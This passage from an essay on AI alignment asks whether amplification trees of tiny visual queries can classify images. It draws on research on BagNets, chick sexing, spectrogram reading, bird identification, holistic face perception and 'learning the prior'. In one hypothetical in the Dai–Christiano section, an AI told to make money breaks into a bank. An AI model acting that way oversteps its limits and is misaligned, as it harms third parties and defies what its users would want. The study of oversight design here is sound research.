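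This kind of evidence also fails in predictable ways. The network labeled one photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" based on the curved green edges of some cucumber. Lettering on a T-shirt can lead it to label the image "book jacket". Anyone who saw the whole picture would correct these mistakes immediately. In a tree, someone higher up would have to ask what the green edges belonged to.

Ordinary networks resemble BagNets in some ways. Brendel and Bethge scrambled the layout of photographs while preserving their textures. VGG-16 still reached 79.4% accuracy on the scrambled pictures, while people found many of them very hard to recognize. Covering several parts of a picture at once affected VGG-16 by roughly the sum of the effects of covering each part alone, provided the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from this sum, which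 suggests that part of their advantage comes from relating distant parts of a picture.

### What a sum cannot do

Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture containing only five unconnected wheels. For a BagNet, this would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle, which has two. ImageNet contains no such pictures, so this weakness seldom causes errors there. Likewise, adding up the evidence from each part can't distinguish Biederman's cup from his pail if they differ only in how their parts are joined.

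Adding up separate judgements can't solve some tasks, however good each judgement is. Suppose a picture has one shape on the left and one on the right, each either a circle or a square, and the question is whether they match. On the left, a circle adds *a* points to the score for "match" and a square adds *b*. On the right, a circle adds *c* and a square adds *d*. The two matching pictures then score *a + c* and *b + d*, and the other two score *a + d* and *b + c*. Both pairs of scores add up to *a + b + c + d*, so no choice of numbers can put both matching pictures above a threshold and both of the others below it. In meta-execution, a single query comparing the two shapes would be enough.

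Networks that combine information from the whole picture can learn to tell whether two shapes are the same. Earlier researchers had found that small networks did badly at this, and some took it as a sign that the task requires feedback like that in the brain. Funke and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet without feedback on 23 visual puzzles, including some of this type. With 28,000 example images, it reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles.

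It can be hard to tell in advance whether a task needs relations. Funke and colleagues drew pictures with one large outline, either closed or with a gap, surrounded by shorter loose lines. People judged whether the outline was closed with 88.4% accuracy. BagNet-33 reached almost 90% using patches of at most 33 by 33 pixels from each 256 by 256 picture, even though the task seems to require following the outline all the way round. It relied on an unintended clue in the drawings. All the distracting lines consisted of long segments, so a loose end on a short segment could belong only to an outline with a gap. This clue was no longer reliable when the researchers added distractors with shorter segments. The ResNet they trained on the same task scored 99.95% and still did well with the new distractors, but its accuracy fell to nearly chance when the lines changed colour or thickness.

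Anyone who tests a group on pictures would face the same problem. A group that found the loose ends would seem able to recognize closed outlines with tiny queries, when it had only noticed something about the test. Similar categories are a more ordinary problem. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum found that with small patches their network often failed on one of two related categories, such as cars and trucks, because the most informative pieces of both were wheels, so they replaced some of the categories with less similar ones.

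Modern systems that answer questions about pictures also name objects better than they handle shapes and positions. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave three leading models 51 tests of human vision. The models excelled at straightforward object recognition, but their weaknesses in simpler visual abilities would be clinically significant in a person. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models did much better on the outlines of recognizable objects than on abstract shapes, and fell well short of people overall. Both studies date from early 2025, so newer models may do better. The results suggest that even a very good score for naming objects is weak evidence that a system, or a group of people, can work out how the parts of a picture are related.

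Relations between objects can also be informative without any pixels. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) studied "blind recognition", the task of naming an object in a picture without any information about its appearance. The only clues are the other things in the picture and the object's position and size relative to them. How much each clue helped varied considerably between collections of pictures. An agent near the top of a tree of questions has to work without seeing the pixels in much the same way.

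## Has skilled perception been turned into explicit questions before?

An agent who never sees the pixels depends on whoever chose the questions. Nobody has written a good list of questions for recognizing cats, but researchers have tried to write lists for a few visual skills that normally take years to learn, such as telling male chicks from female ones, reading speech from a picture of its sound, and identifying birds. The people who answered these questions could always look at the whole picture, so the results are much more informative about whether anyone can find the right questions than about whether people could answer them from small patches.

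### One question about a day-old chick

Egg producers want to remove male chicks within hours of hatching, to avoid feeding birds that will never lay. Professional sexers judge a chick's sex by looking for about half a second at the bead, a pinhead-sized bump inside its vent. They can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, reports that sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide.

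*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) gives a simple rule that explains much of the skill. Biederman had puzzled over a published page of 18 pictures on and off for almost two decades without being able to tell the males from the females. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they could see that the male's genital bead bulges outward, while the female's is flat or concave.

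They tested the rule on 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. Everyone first sorted the 18 pictures, knowing that nine showed males and nine showed females. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet of instructions. It told them to find the two large lobes near the bottom of the picture, look between or just above the ends of the lobes, and decide whether the swelling there was round like a ball (male) or pointed or flat (female). Both groups then sorted the pictures again in a new order. Five professionals, who had worked full time for 24 years on average, sorted the same pictures:

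| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | not tested |

The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards, which is higher than the 0.57 between two random halves of the professional group. This is good evidence that the rule captures much of what the professionals use, and isn't just a different way of getting the right answer.

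The comparison of accuracies favors the novices, though. The pictures came from an article about rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had seen pictures of this kind before. Weighting each picture by how often its type occurs in ordinary flocks raises the professionals' accuracy to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. Biederman and Shiffrar also worked out the rule from the same 18 pictures they used for the test, so the novices might have done worse on new ones.

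The pictures also left out much of the real job. A sexer has to open the vent by hand and decide quickly, because the handling can injure the chick. If the bead is hard to read, the sexer can squeeze and release it to see how its shape changes. A picture shows the bead from only one angle. In one picture, a concave female bead looked convex, and all five professionals called it male.

The novices were far from accurate enough to do the job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right 97.2% of the time to break even. An instructed novice who was right 89.8% of the time would have lost about $27 for every thousand chicks.

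One question was enough to get this far because it only had to separate two categories, and because a bulge is recognizable from almost any angle. Most of the difficulty was knowing where to look. The remaining mistakes are harder to remove. Professionals estimated that they reached 95% accuracy in about ten weeks but needed two to six years to reach their best, and they spent much of that time learning rare types in which the bulge isn't apparent. One sexer counted 45 types of each sex, and another had heard that there were over 1,000. Complete instructions might therefore consist of one good question and a long list of exceptions.

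The sheet of instructions already broke the task into finding the lobes, finding the bead between them, and judging its shape. In meta-execution, each step could go to a different agent, with a pointer to the part of the picture the previous agent found. But the last step is still a judgment of shape, which the novices made at a glance.

### Reading speech by eye

A spectrogram is a picture of sound. Time runs from left to right, pitch runs from bottom to top, and dark areas show where the sound has most energy. For decades it was unclear whether anyone could read speech from one, until Victor Zue, a speech scientist, taught himself to do it well. *Speech as Patterns on Paper* (Cole, Rudnicky, Zue and Reddy, 1980) reports that when Zue wrote down the speech sounds in a sentence without knowing the words, he agreed with a panel of phoneticians 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the scoring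 method.

Rudnicky, Cole and Zue (1978), in *Performance of an expert spectrogram reader. II*, analysed videotapes of the expert at work to find out what he knew and in what order he used it. He first divided the spectrogram into segments, usually in a single pass, and then labelled them. Some of the cues are simple visual contrasts, like the bulge of the bead, and are easy to put into words. According to Biederman and Shiffrar, another group found that learners took a gap as a sign that the speaker had closed off the air for a consonant, and a fuzzy patch as a sign of a hissing sound such as *s*.

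Reading was still slow and hard to learn. With practice, the expert cut his time per segment from about 12 seconds to 3, but people speak at around ten sounds a second. Five students with some training labelled about half the segments correctly on their first guess. Researchers had blamed the difficulty partly on the need for context to divide a spectrogram correctly. Gabrys (1990) examined this possibility in *Difficulty in Learning to Read Speech Spectograms*. A learner may have to identify a sound to see where it ends, just as someone dividing a photograph into parts may have to recognize a cat to find its outline.

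Since the expert could explain so many of his decisions, researchers hoped to turn the explanations into a program. Lamel made a careful attempt in *Formalizing Knowledge Used in Spectrogram Reading* (1988). Lamel, who had learned to read spectrograms from Zue, concentrated on stop consonants, such as *p*, *t* and *k*. First, five readers identified stops in the speech of 299 people. They saw only the stop and the sounds next to it, so they couldn't guess the word. Their first choices were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the context, compared with 85% to 97% for people who listened to the same material.

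Lamel then wrote a system of explicit rules meant to reproduce both the readers' descriptions and their reasoning. Its first choice was correct for 88% of 94 sounds, and one of its first two choices was correct for 96%. These scores aren't comparable with the readers' own lower scores, because Lamel had selected sounds that people had both heard and read correctly. The system's first choice was therefore wrong for about one in eight sounds that people had identified correctly.

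The system was also much harder to build than Lamel had expected. The rules for weighing the cues were harder to program than the cues themselves, which were fairly easy. Readers could follow one piece of evidence while ignoring another that contradicted it, and could not fully say how they decided which to trust. Lamel concluded that far more goes on in people's vision and thinking than they express, even when asked to explain themselves.

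### What statistics replaced

While Lamel was writing rules, much of the speech recognition field was adopting hidden Markov models, which learn from recordings how to weigh the evidence. These models represent a word as a chain of hidden states, each covering part of a speech sound. Training sets the probability that each state produces a given set of acoustic measurements, and the probability that it leads to each possible next state. The recognizer then looks for the sequence of words that best accounts for the whole recording.

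Engineers don't have to write rules telling such a system what a gap means or what to do when two cues disagree. Each measurement makes some states more likely and others less likely, and the system uses these probabilities to resolve conflicts. Statistical systems displaced the rule-based ones, and neural networks trained on far more speech displaced most of the earlier statistical systems during the 2010s. For years, engineers still supplied dictionaries listing the sounds in each word, because people could state those reliably, but they had stopped trying to write down what each sound looks like.

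General-purpose AI models that accept pictures have not learned to read words from spectrograms just by seeing examples. In *Seeing isn't Hearing*, Loakman, James and Lin (2025) showed such models spectrograms and sound waves of more than 4,000 English words and asked them to choose the right transcription from four similar ones. The models rarely did better than chance, even after extra training on examples. The researchers concluded that models need specific knowledge of how to interpret the pictures, as well as examples of pictures matched with answers. Coarser distinctions are easier for models. In *Vision Language Models Are Few-Shot Audio Spectrogram Classifiers* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted spectrograms into types of sound and could do better than human experts, especially after seeing a few examples. Newer models may have improved on both tasks.

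### Twenty questions about a bird

Field guides had already set down the cues for identifying birds. Most people can't tell one warbler from another, but they can say whether a bird's belly is yellow. Branson, Wah and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop*, used this to build a visual version of twenty questions. A person answers questions about a photograph of a bird, and after each answer the computer updates its guess and uses it to choose the next question.

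The computer needs a way to compare questions before it knows the answers. Branson, Van Horn and colleagues (2014), in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind*, explain the method in detail. If p(c) is the current probability that the bird belongs to species c, the uncertainty that remains is the entropy

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over all species. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. A question q has several possible answers u, each with a probability p(u) and each leaving a different entropy H(u) behind. The expected gain is

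gain(q) = Σ p(u) × [H − H(u)],

and the computer asks the question with the largest gain.

If 200 species are equally likely at first, the entropy is log₂ 200, or about 7.64 bits. A question that splits them into two groups of 100 removes one bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can remove on average. A question to which the answer is "yes" for only 20 species removes 0.47 bits on average, because the likely "no" leaves 180 candidates. Seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁷ = 128 species and eight can distinguish 256, so a method for identifying all 200 must allow for at least eight reliable answers. In a simulation by Branson and colleagues that used no computer vision, accuracy reached 100% within eight questions when every answer agreed with the reference description of the species.

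### What happens when people answer differently

Real answers were much less reliable. Branson and colleagues collected them from online workers, who answered questions about 312 visible features for each of 11,788 photographs. When the computer treated every answer as correct, it never identified more than about 20% of the birds correctly, because a single answer that disagreed with the reference description permanently eliminated the correct species. If eight answers each agree with the description 82% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight agree is also about 20%.

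Careful workers give many of these answers. Two people may use different names for the same shade of brown, and a worker who sees a wing in shadow may call it black. The system therefore estimated, for each species, what share of workers would say "yes" to each question. When an estimate was based on few answers, the system moved it toward the average for all birds. After each answer, it multiplied the probability of every species by the share of workers who would give that answer for that species, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. An unexpected answer now made the correct species less likely without eliminating it.

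This also makes some mistakes useful. If most people call a species' breast brown when the guide says buff, the answer "brown" is evidence for that species. With the learned shares, accuracy kept rising as people answered more questions. The system identified one bird correctly even though people had called its white belly red and made two other mistakes about its colours.

Noise still makes identification more expensive. The following calculation is an illustration that assumes each yes-or-no answer is wrong at random with a fixed probability:

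| Wrong answers | Most information per answer | Answers needed for 200 species |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | at least 8 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | at least 15 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | at least 28 |

These are lower limits for near certainty, and no list of real features splits the species so evenly at every step. Asking more people the same question helps only if they make different mistakes.

### What computer vision added

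Computer vision reduces the number of questions by narrowing the possibilities first. If a program can narrow 200 bird species to ten equally likely ones, the entropy falls from 7.64 bits to 3.32, and four reliable yes-or-no answers are enough. The program can help even when its top guess is wrong, as long as it rates the right species as more likely than most of the others.

The 2010 experiment used 6,033 photographs and 25 questions that covered 288 features. Hays reports in *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing* that computer vision reduced the average number of questions from 11.11 to 6.43. Computer vision alone identified 19% of the birds, questions alone identified 66%, and both together identified 69%. Adding computer vision therefore reduced the number of questions more than it improved accuracy. The average could fall below the minimum of eight because some questions offered many possible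 answers and the program had already supplied part of the information.

By 2014, the vision program could identify about 55% of the birds without help, though on a newer collection of photographs. Branson and colleagues also began to take the length of each question into account. Instead of the question with the largest gain, the computer asked the one with the largest gain per second of human time. They let it ask people to click on a part, such as the beak, which corrects the program if it has misjudged how the bird is standing. In simulations based on the recorded answers, the average time per bird was as follows:

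| What the computer can use | Human time |
|---|---|
| Questions without computer vision | 76.66 seconds |
| Vision and yes-or-no questions | 27.59 seconds |
| Vision and questions with several options | 23.06 seconds |
| The same, with clicks on parts | 20.53 seconds |

The choice of questions mattered about as much as their form. Random questions took 42.27 seconds, questions chosen for their gain took 32.52, and questions chosen for their gain per second took 20.53.

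These times leave out a difficult step. The simulations stopped as soon as the correct species came first in the computer's list, as if every user could recognize it there. In a live trial, users had to compare their bird with sample photographs and decide for themselves. Twenty people with no birding experience took 73.7 seconds per bird and got 54% right. Part of the shortfall came from an earlier vision program that was only 30% accurate. But comparing a bird with photographs takes the kind of perception that the questions were supposed to replace, and nobody broke that step into questions.

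### Whole birds and named parts

The questions also relied on people's vision in a less obvious way. Everyone who answered saw the whole bird. To say what colour a wing is, a person first has to find the bird among the branches, work out which way it is facing, and pick out the wing. People do this so easily that none of the questions covers these steps.

The vision program's results show how much that unspoken step matters. The program identified 28.2% of the birds using features of the whole photograph, 55.3% when it first estimated where the parts were and then examined each one, and 64.5% when it had the true positions of the parts. For birds, as for chicks, knowing where to look was a large part of the skill. Overseers who see six pixels each would have to find the wing before they could answer the first question about it, and the bird experiments don't show how they could do that.

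Both the chick rule and the bird questions worked because somebody had already found cues that people could name. Finding such cues can take a long time. Farmers had kept chickens for centuries before researchers in Japan worked out how to sex newly hatched chicks in the 1920s. The bird questions came from a birding website, which drew on what naturalists already knew. The eight-question minimum measures only the work of using a good list of questions. A group that starts with only a photograph of a cat would also have to make the list.

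Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, point out that features people can name may take a lot of effort to collect and still fail to separate the categories. In the bird experiments, for example, a vision program that had to describe each bird by the 312 named features before choosing a species was right 43.4% of the time, while one that learned directly what distinguished each species was right 53.4% of the time. Branson and colleagues suggest that the named features may leave out too much. Any such list would also lack whatever people recognize but cannot name.

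Each case also had a fixed set of categories: two sexes, a handful of stop consonants, or 200 species. The entropy formula needs such a list because it measures uncertainty over known alternatives. If someone photographs a species that isn't on the list, good answers will lead the computer to assign a high probability to the most similar species that is. Adding a species is fairly easy as long as the existing features describe it. For example, the guide might show that a new bird has a blue crown, and the system can then use data on how people answer for other blue-crowned birds. A bird that differs from similar species in a way no one has yet named would need a new question first.

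## What about things people recognise but cannot describe?

Wei Dai challenged Christiano's conclusion that the pixel debates showed amplification could classify images. Dai's example was telling apart two particular people who look alike. People who know both can reliably say which one is in a photograph, but they rely on subtle differences in features or proportions that they can't state from memory. They can't look the differences up either, as they could for two bird species that naturalists have described, because nobody has written them down. A tree of questions can only use what somebody can put into a question or a reply, so Dai expected it to work only for categories whose differences the overseer explicitly understands.

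The words "from memory" rule out photographs. An observer who had photographs of both people side by side might well notice that one has a wider nose, but a stranger could notice that just as easily. The group would be learning something new from the photographs, rather than using the tacit knowledge that lets someone who knows the lookalikes tell them apart without being able to say how.

### A sentence that no translator reads whole

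Dai first made this argument about translation. A fluent translator has learned from a vast number of sentences, and often the only way to get at that knowledge is to give the translator something to translate. Dai compared this to a trained neural network, which stores information in the strengths of its connections and produces useful outputs only for the kind of input it was trained on. A whole sentence is that kind of input for a translator, but a question about the grammatical role of one phrase may not be. Similarly, people learn to recognise whole faces, so a question about a patch of cheek may not draw on what they have learned.

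Christiano accepted the example and expected the loss to grow as amplification split the work further. Eventually the group might know no French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary.

Dai worried less about losing French than about losing the unspoken knowledge of language and of what people want that an assistant uses to interpret a request. Many sentences are ambiguous in ways that only a fluent speaker notices, so a group that handled requests in tiny pieces might take them too literally without realizing it. Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and breaks into a bank because it doesn't know that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence rather than a failure to try to help, and he thought a capable system could probably avoid such an obvious mistake. But he agreed that the group would have to acquire much of that competence because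 it wouldn't have it at the start.

### A nose alone and a nose in a face

Tanaka and Farah (1993), in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, tested how much people depend on seeing a whole face. They taught students the names of six computer-drawn men whose faces differed only in their eyes, noses and mouths. Each feature came in three versions, and each version appeared in two of the faces, so no single feature identified anyone.

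The students then took two kinds of test. In one, they saw two noses and had to say which was Larry's. In the other, they saw two complete faces that were identical except for those same noses, and had to say which was Larry. Guessing would give 50% in both. Tanaka and Farah ran the experiment three times, with 20 students each time, and compared ordinary faces with scrambled faces, upside-down faces and houses:

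| What people had learned | Part shown alone | Part shown in the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (first experiment) | 62% | 73% |
| Scrambled faces | 71% | 64% |
| Faces (second experiment) | 65% | 74% |
| Upside-down faces | 64% | 65% |
| Faces (third experiment) | 65% | 77% |
| Houses | 81% | 79% |

Only ordinary upright faces showed a clear advantage for the whole. The gain of 9 to 12 points understates the effect, because much of the score comes from guessing. If students either knew the answer or guessed at random, the share who knew it rose from about 24% to 46% in the first experiment. House parts were easier to identify than face parts, which complicates the comparison between faces and houses. But the scrambled and upside-down faces had the same features as the ordinary ones, so the difficulty of the features can't explain why they showed no clear advantage.

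The rest of the face helped the students even though it was the same in both alternatives and so contained no clue to the right answer. This is a problem for a tree of queries, because an agent who receives only the nose loses that help, and no other agent can restore it by reporting a difference elsewhere. Still, the students did better than chance with isolated features. If three agents each judged one feature with 65% accuracy and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 72% of the time. People comparing two whole faces that differed in all three features would presumably do even better, but Tanaka and Farah didn't test that.

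The rest of a face can make part of it harder to recognise. In *Configurational Information in Face Perception*, Young, Hellawell and Hay (1987) joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another. When the halves were aligned, together they looked like a third person, and viewers had trouble identifying either half. The difficulty disappeared when the picture was upside down. In a similar effect, which *The composite face effect is robust against perceptual misfit* calls the "presidential illusion", Bill Clinton's eyes, nose and mouth are hard to recognise inside Al Gore's hair and outline.

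Later tests measured how much the rest of a face influences people when they try to judge one part of it. In *Validation of the Vanderbilt Holistic Face Processing Test*, 115 people had to judge one part and ignore the others. The published statistics imply that they scored about 20 percentage points higher when the irrelevant parts pointed to the correct answer than when they pointed to a wrong one.

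An agent who never saw the irrelevant half couldn't be misled by it, so splitting up a face would remove this kind of error. Police composites, the likenesses of suspects that witnesses assemble with software, often feature by feature, may be an example. According to *Holistic face processing can inhibit recognition of forensic facial composites*, some composites were good enough for people to match them to a picture of the right person about half the time, yet only 2% to 3% of attempts to identify the person from the composite succeeded. If a few wrong features spoil the overall impression, a group that compared features separately might learn more from a composite than someone who looked at it normally. But matching a composite to a picture is also much easier than naming someone from memory, which accounts for an unknown share of the gap.

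### Do people really see a face all at once?

Tanaka and Farah proposed that people store a face more or less as a template, without storing the eyes, nose and mouth separately. Few researchers now draw such a strong conclusion from these experiments. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence and concluded that people do process faces as wholes, but probably not with a single template. *A featural account for own-face processing* reports that the part-whole effect, the composite effect and the cost of turning a face upside down correlate poorly with each other. They may therefore measure different things. *Facilitation and interference are asymmetric in holistic face processing* points out that the term "holistic" lacks a clear meaning, and that most of the evidence shows only that one part of a face influences how people judge another.

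Accuracy alone can't settle what is happening, because several mechanisms would produce the same mistakes. Cheng and Little (2025), in *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, used response times instead. They drew simple faces that varied in the distance between the eyes and the height of the lips. People had to use both measurements to decide which of two categories a face belonged to, and each measurement could be easy or hard to judge. Cheng and Little then compared four average times:

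contrast = (both hard − only eyes hard) − (only lips hard − both easy)

With invented times in milliseconds, it works like this:

| How people combine eyes and lips | Both hard | Only eyes hard | Only lips hard | Both easy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 800 | 700 | 700 | 600 | 0 |
| Both at once, finishing with the slower | 400 | 400 | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| Pooled into one total | 600 | 400 | 400 | 300 | +100 |

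In the first row, an easy measurement takes 300 milliseconds and a hard one takes 400, and the two times are added together. In the second, only the slower measurement determines the total time. In the third, evidence from both measurements is pooled in a single running total, and an easy measurement supplies it twice as fast as a hard one. Pooling is the closest of the three to seeing a face as one thing.

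The drawn faces produced the usual composite effect, but Cheng and Little found no strong evidence of pooling. In the best-fitting model, people judged the two halves of the face one after the other on some trials and simultaneously on others. They judged them one after the other more often when the halves were out of line. Fifić and Townsend had earlier found some signs of pooling in similar drawings, so the result may depend on details of the task. Sorting drawings by two measurements is also very different from recognizing a friend.

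If Cheng and Little are right about ordinary faces too, a tree could divide the work the same way, with one agent judging the eyes, another the lips and a third combining the replies. But Dai's objection doesn't depend on whether they are right. People might judge the distance between the eyes separately from other features and still be unable to say what distance they expect to see on a friend's face. A skill can still have an explanation that the people who have it can't give. Professional chick sexers couldn't explain theirs, yet a single question about the shape of a bead captured much of it. Dai's lookalikes show that asking the people who have a skill may be a poor way to find the right questions.

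### Losing a skill and getting it back

Christiano wanted to break tasks down anyway, because he hoped the group could relearn lost skills from outside sources and store the results for later. A group that had to tell the lookalikes apart could examine labelled photographs of both, or ask a friend of the lookalikes.

Asking the friend brings back the security problem, because the friend needs to see the whole photograph, which is far larger than any query Christiano considered safe. Dai pointed out that the group still faces the same choice. It can show outside experts large inputs and risk learning from people whom an attack has corrupted, or it can show them small inputs and lose the information it wanted. Christiano acknowledged that using outside information means trading off benefits against risks, but he thought the proposal might at least separate that problem from the problem of training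 the AI.

A group that learns from examples doesn't need to consult the friend, but Dai doubted that a group working in small pieces could learn this way. In sketching how to interpret a sentence, Christiano assumed that the overseers knew some linguistics. They might never have heard of implicature, which is suggesting something without stating it, as "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there. The group would then have to discover the idea for itself to translate as well as an ordinary trained model. Dai concluded that it would need to be able to do science in general. This would also make the proposal very hard to refute, because a defender could answer that the group would eventually invent the tools for any task a critic named.

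Christiano didn't think the group had to do science. An ordinary model learns to translate without discovering linguistics, so it must use some other mechanism, and the group should use the same one. Sometimes that mechanism will be a rule that works well in practice but has no detectable structure. His example was a black box containing a random circuit of 20 gates. Anyone who can observe only its inputs and outputs will eventually have to guess and check, however clever they are. In such cases, the group should adopt the rule too, in a safe form. He thought the main danger was a rule that pursued its own goals, but he expected such a rule to have internal structure that the group could find.

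That answer seems right about what the group would need, but it doesn't explain how the group would get it. Ordinary training finds rules by trying enormous numbers of small changes and keeping those that reduce the error. Christiano had called it "scary business" to search the same way for trees of questions that happen to do well, because doing so brings back the usual risks of machine learning. When Dai pressed him, he said the group would need some trial and error, but should use it carefully and as little as possible.

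It is also unclear how a tree would learn from a mistake. When a neural network misnames a face in training, the training procedure calculates how a small change to each connection would have affected the error and adjusts them all. Saunders suggested an equivalent for the tree, in which the group would start from the correct answer at the top, ask how each reply below it should have differed, then ask the same about the replies below those. He estimated that one pass would take about as much work as the original run, though the group might need many passes.

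Dai saw two obstacles to repairing mistakes. First, several combinations of replies could explain the same mistake. Second, a programmer who repairs translation software checks whether its intermediate results make sense, which requires the feeling for language that the tree lacks. Christiano didn't expect to make such repairs. He would instead add each failure to a stored body of experience and trust whatever method the group used to make decisions from it.

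### Searching for a description

Christiano proposed a method called learning the prior in 2020. A computer searches for a description that works, so people don't have to describe what they recognise. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explained a simplified version with an example about dogs.

Suppose people who don't know dog breeds have to label photographs by breed. They have a large set of labelled photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network trained on the labelled set might learn that a white lower half means "husky", since this fits those photographs as well as anything about the dog does. People would find that rule absurd because they would expect "husky" to refer to a kind of dog, even if they had never seen one.

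The method therefore looks for a text, called z, that scores well on two counts. One is how plausible people find the text in itself. The other is how well people can label the training photographs when they take the text as given. For photographs x with labels y, the score is

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where P(z) is the plausibility that people assign to the text, P(y | x, z) is the probability that they give to the correct label when they use it, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. A good text might say that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, that a greyhound is tall and very skinny, and so on.

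People can't rate every text that a computer tries, so they would compare pairs of texts or labels, and two models would learn to predict their judgements. The computer would use those predictions to search for a better text, while people kept judging the latest candidates to keep the predictions accurate. People would then use the best text to label some of the new photographs, and a last model would learn to imitate those labels and label the rest. The step from snow to grass would depend on people applying a sensible description, and the model would only have to copy them on photographs of the same kind.

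The two parts of the score, plausibility and fit, can favour different texts. Suppose people find the description of a wolf-like dog 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels. With natural logarithms, the description starts 6.9 points ahead, and it wins if both fit the training photographs equally well. But the score counts plausibility only once, while it counts fit for every photograph. If the description led people to give each correct label a probability of 90% and the rule led them to give it 91%, the rule would gain 0.011 points per photograph and take the lead after about 625 of them. A better text might say what a husky looks like and add that the huskies in this collection stand on snow. People could then ignore the snow when they looked at photographs from elsewhere.

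This is the most direct answer to Dai's lookalikes, because nobody has to explain how they tell the lookalikes apart. The search could try different texts about eyebrows, ears and chins until it found one that let strangers label the photographs correctly. Each person would consider only one photograph at a time, and wouldn't need to study the whole collection to find the pattern, as a scientist would.

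Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked how this method differed from training a system to predict the labels and explain itself, and penalizing explanations that sounded suspicious. Barnes replied that such a system's explanations might have nothing to do with how it makes its predictions. By contrast, this method gives the text credit only for what people can do with it.

Christiano expected the final classifier, like one trained in the ordinary way, to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes designed to fool a network. He expected this because the classifier would still be a network trained to copy people's answers.

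### Who could judge such a long text?

People can easily assess a few sentences about huskies, but a text containing everything a vision model knows would be extremely long. Christiano thought that describing complex beliefs in words might take many orders of magnitude more space than the model that uses them, and imagined texts of trillions of words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 33,000 working years to read one trillion words.

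He suggested that another model could produce any part of the text on request, so nobody would write it all out. The model would describe each idea in terms of slightly simpler ones until the pieces were short enough for a person to read. Amplification or debate would then help people find the passages that mattered for a given photograph. Pointers similarly let people work on a photograph that nobody sees whole.

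The first term of the score requires people to judge whether the whole text is plausible, which is harder than looking up a passage. Ngo observed that people are bad at assigning probabilities even to fairly simple statements. He also objected that they couldn't judge a long text piece by piece, because its claims might interact in complicated ways. A text with 1,000 claims has 499,500 pairs of claims, and a contradiction might appear only when somebody read three or four claims together. Barnes answered that amplification could help people, and that they would only need to say whether a change made the text more or less plausible. She wasn't sure how serious the problem would be in practice.

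Comparing small changes seems more manageable than rating a library. But it is least reliable when parts of the text depend heavily on each other, because a change that looks harmless in its own paragraph could alter the meaning of a distant one. The search would also favour any text that the judges overrated, so their systematic mistakes could do more damage than occasional random ones.

Finding the text is also difficult, because a computer can't calculate which small change to the words will reduce the error, as it can for a network's numbers in ordinary training. Christiano and Barnes both suggested having people propose descriptions and training a model to imitate the way they explore, so that the search could concentrate on texts that a person might have thought of. For the lookalikes, this could exclude the useful descriptions if people wouldn't think to mention the difference.

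If this worked, it would mainly extend what amplification can do with a reasonable amount of work. Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the proposal, suspected that it wouldn't make amplification any safer. Barnes thought the distinction wasn't very clear. Without a learned text, a group that needed a fact from a large collection of photographs would have to go through the collection each time, give up, or trust an answer it couldn't check. The text would let the group do most of that work once and reuse the result.

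### What words leave to the eye

Even a short, accurate text may be a poor way to teach a visual skill. Barnes expected that explaining how to recognize dog breeds would be much harder than showing someone a few examples, and that people who looked for features they could name might do worse than people who simply learned to see the difference. She suggested adding diagrams of each breed's main characteristics, but a diagram detailed enough to be useful would probably exceed the limit for a low-bandwidth overseer.

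That limit shows a gap in the husky example. The instruction that a husky "looks quite like a wolf" helps people because they can recognize a wolf at a glance. Everyone who uses the text sees the whole photograph and uses this ability without noticing. In a tree where each person sees six pixels, somebody would have to break down the question of whether PICTURE looks like a wolf, which is no easier than breaking down the original question about the husky. Learning the prior can make up for not knowing which features matter, but people still have to see the features.

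Barnes considered how a blind person could identify what an image shows. A text for that person would have to explain how to go through the image pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges were, which would make it extremely long. She proposed that z could instead be a neural network with written notes on what its parts detect. The blind person could read that the detectors for pointy ears, a fluffy coat and a tail were active and conclude that the picture showed a husky. Agents in a tree could use the same method, since they could read a few such reports without receiving any pixels.

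The notes would have to be accurate, though. If someone labelled a snow detector "husky", the network would fit the training photographs just as well. To catch the error, people would need to inspect the connections and notice that the detector responded to snow and not to ears or fur. They can do this when the parts have meanings people can name. But vision networks also contain neurons that respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the features that separate two similar faces might have no names.

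Some informal evidence suggests that people can learn a visual skill from a network. OpenAI's Microscope is a collection of pictures showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to. According to Barnes, the team that made it learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by playing with it. They learned by looking at pictures, so this doesn't show that words could have taught them the same things.

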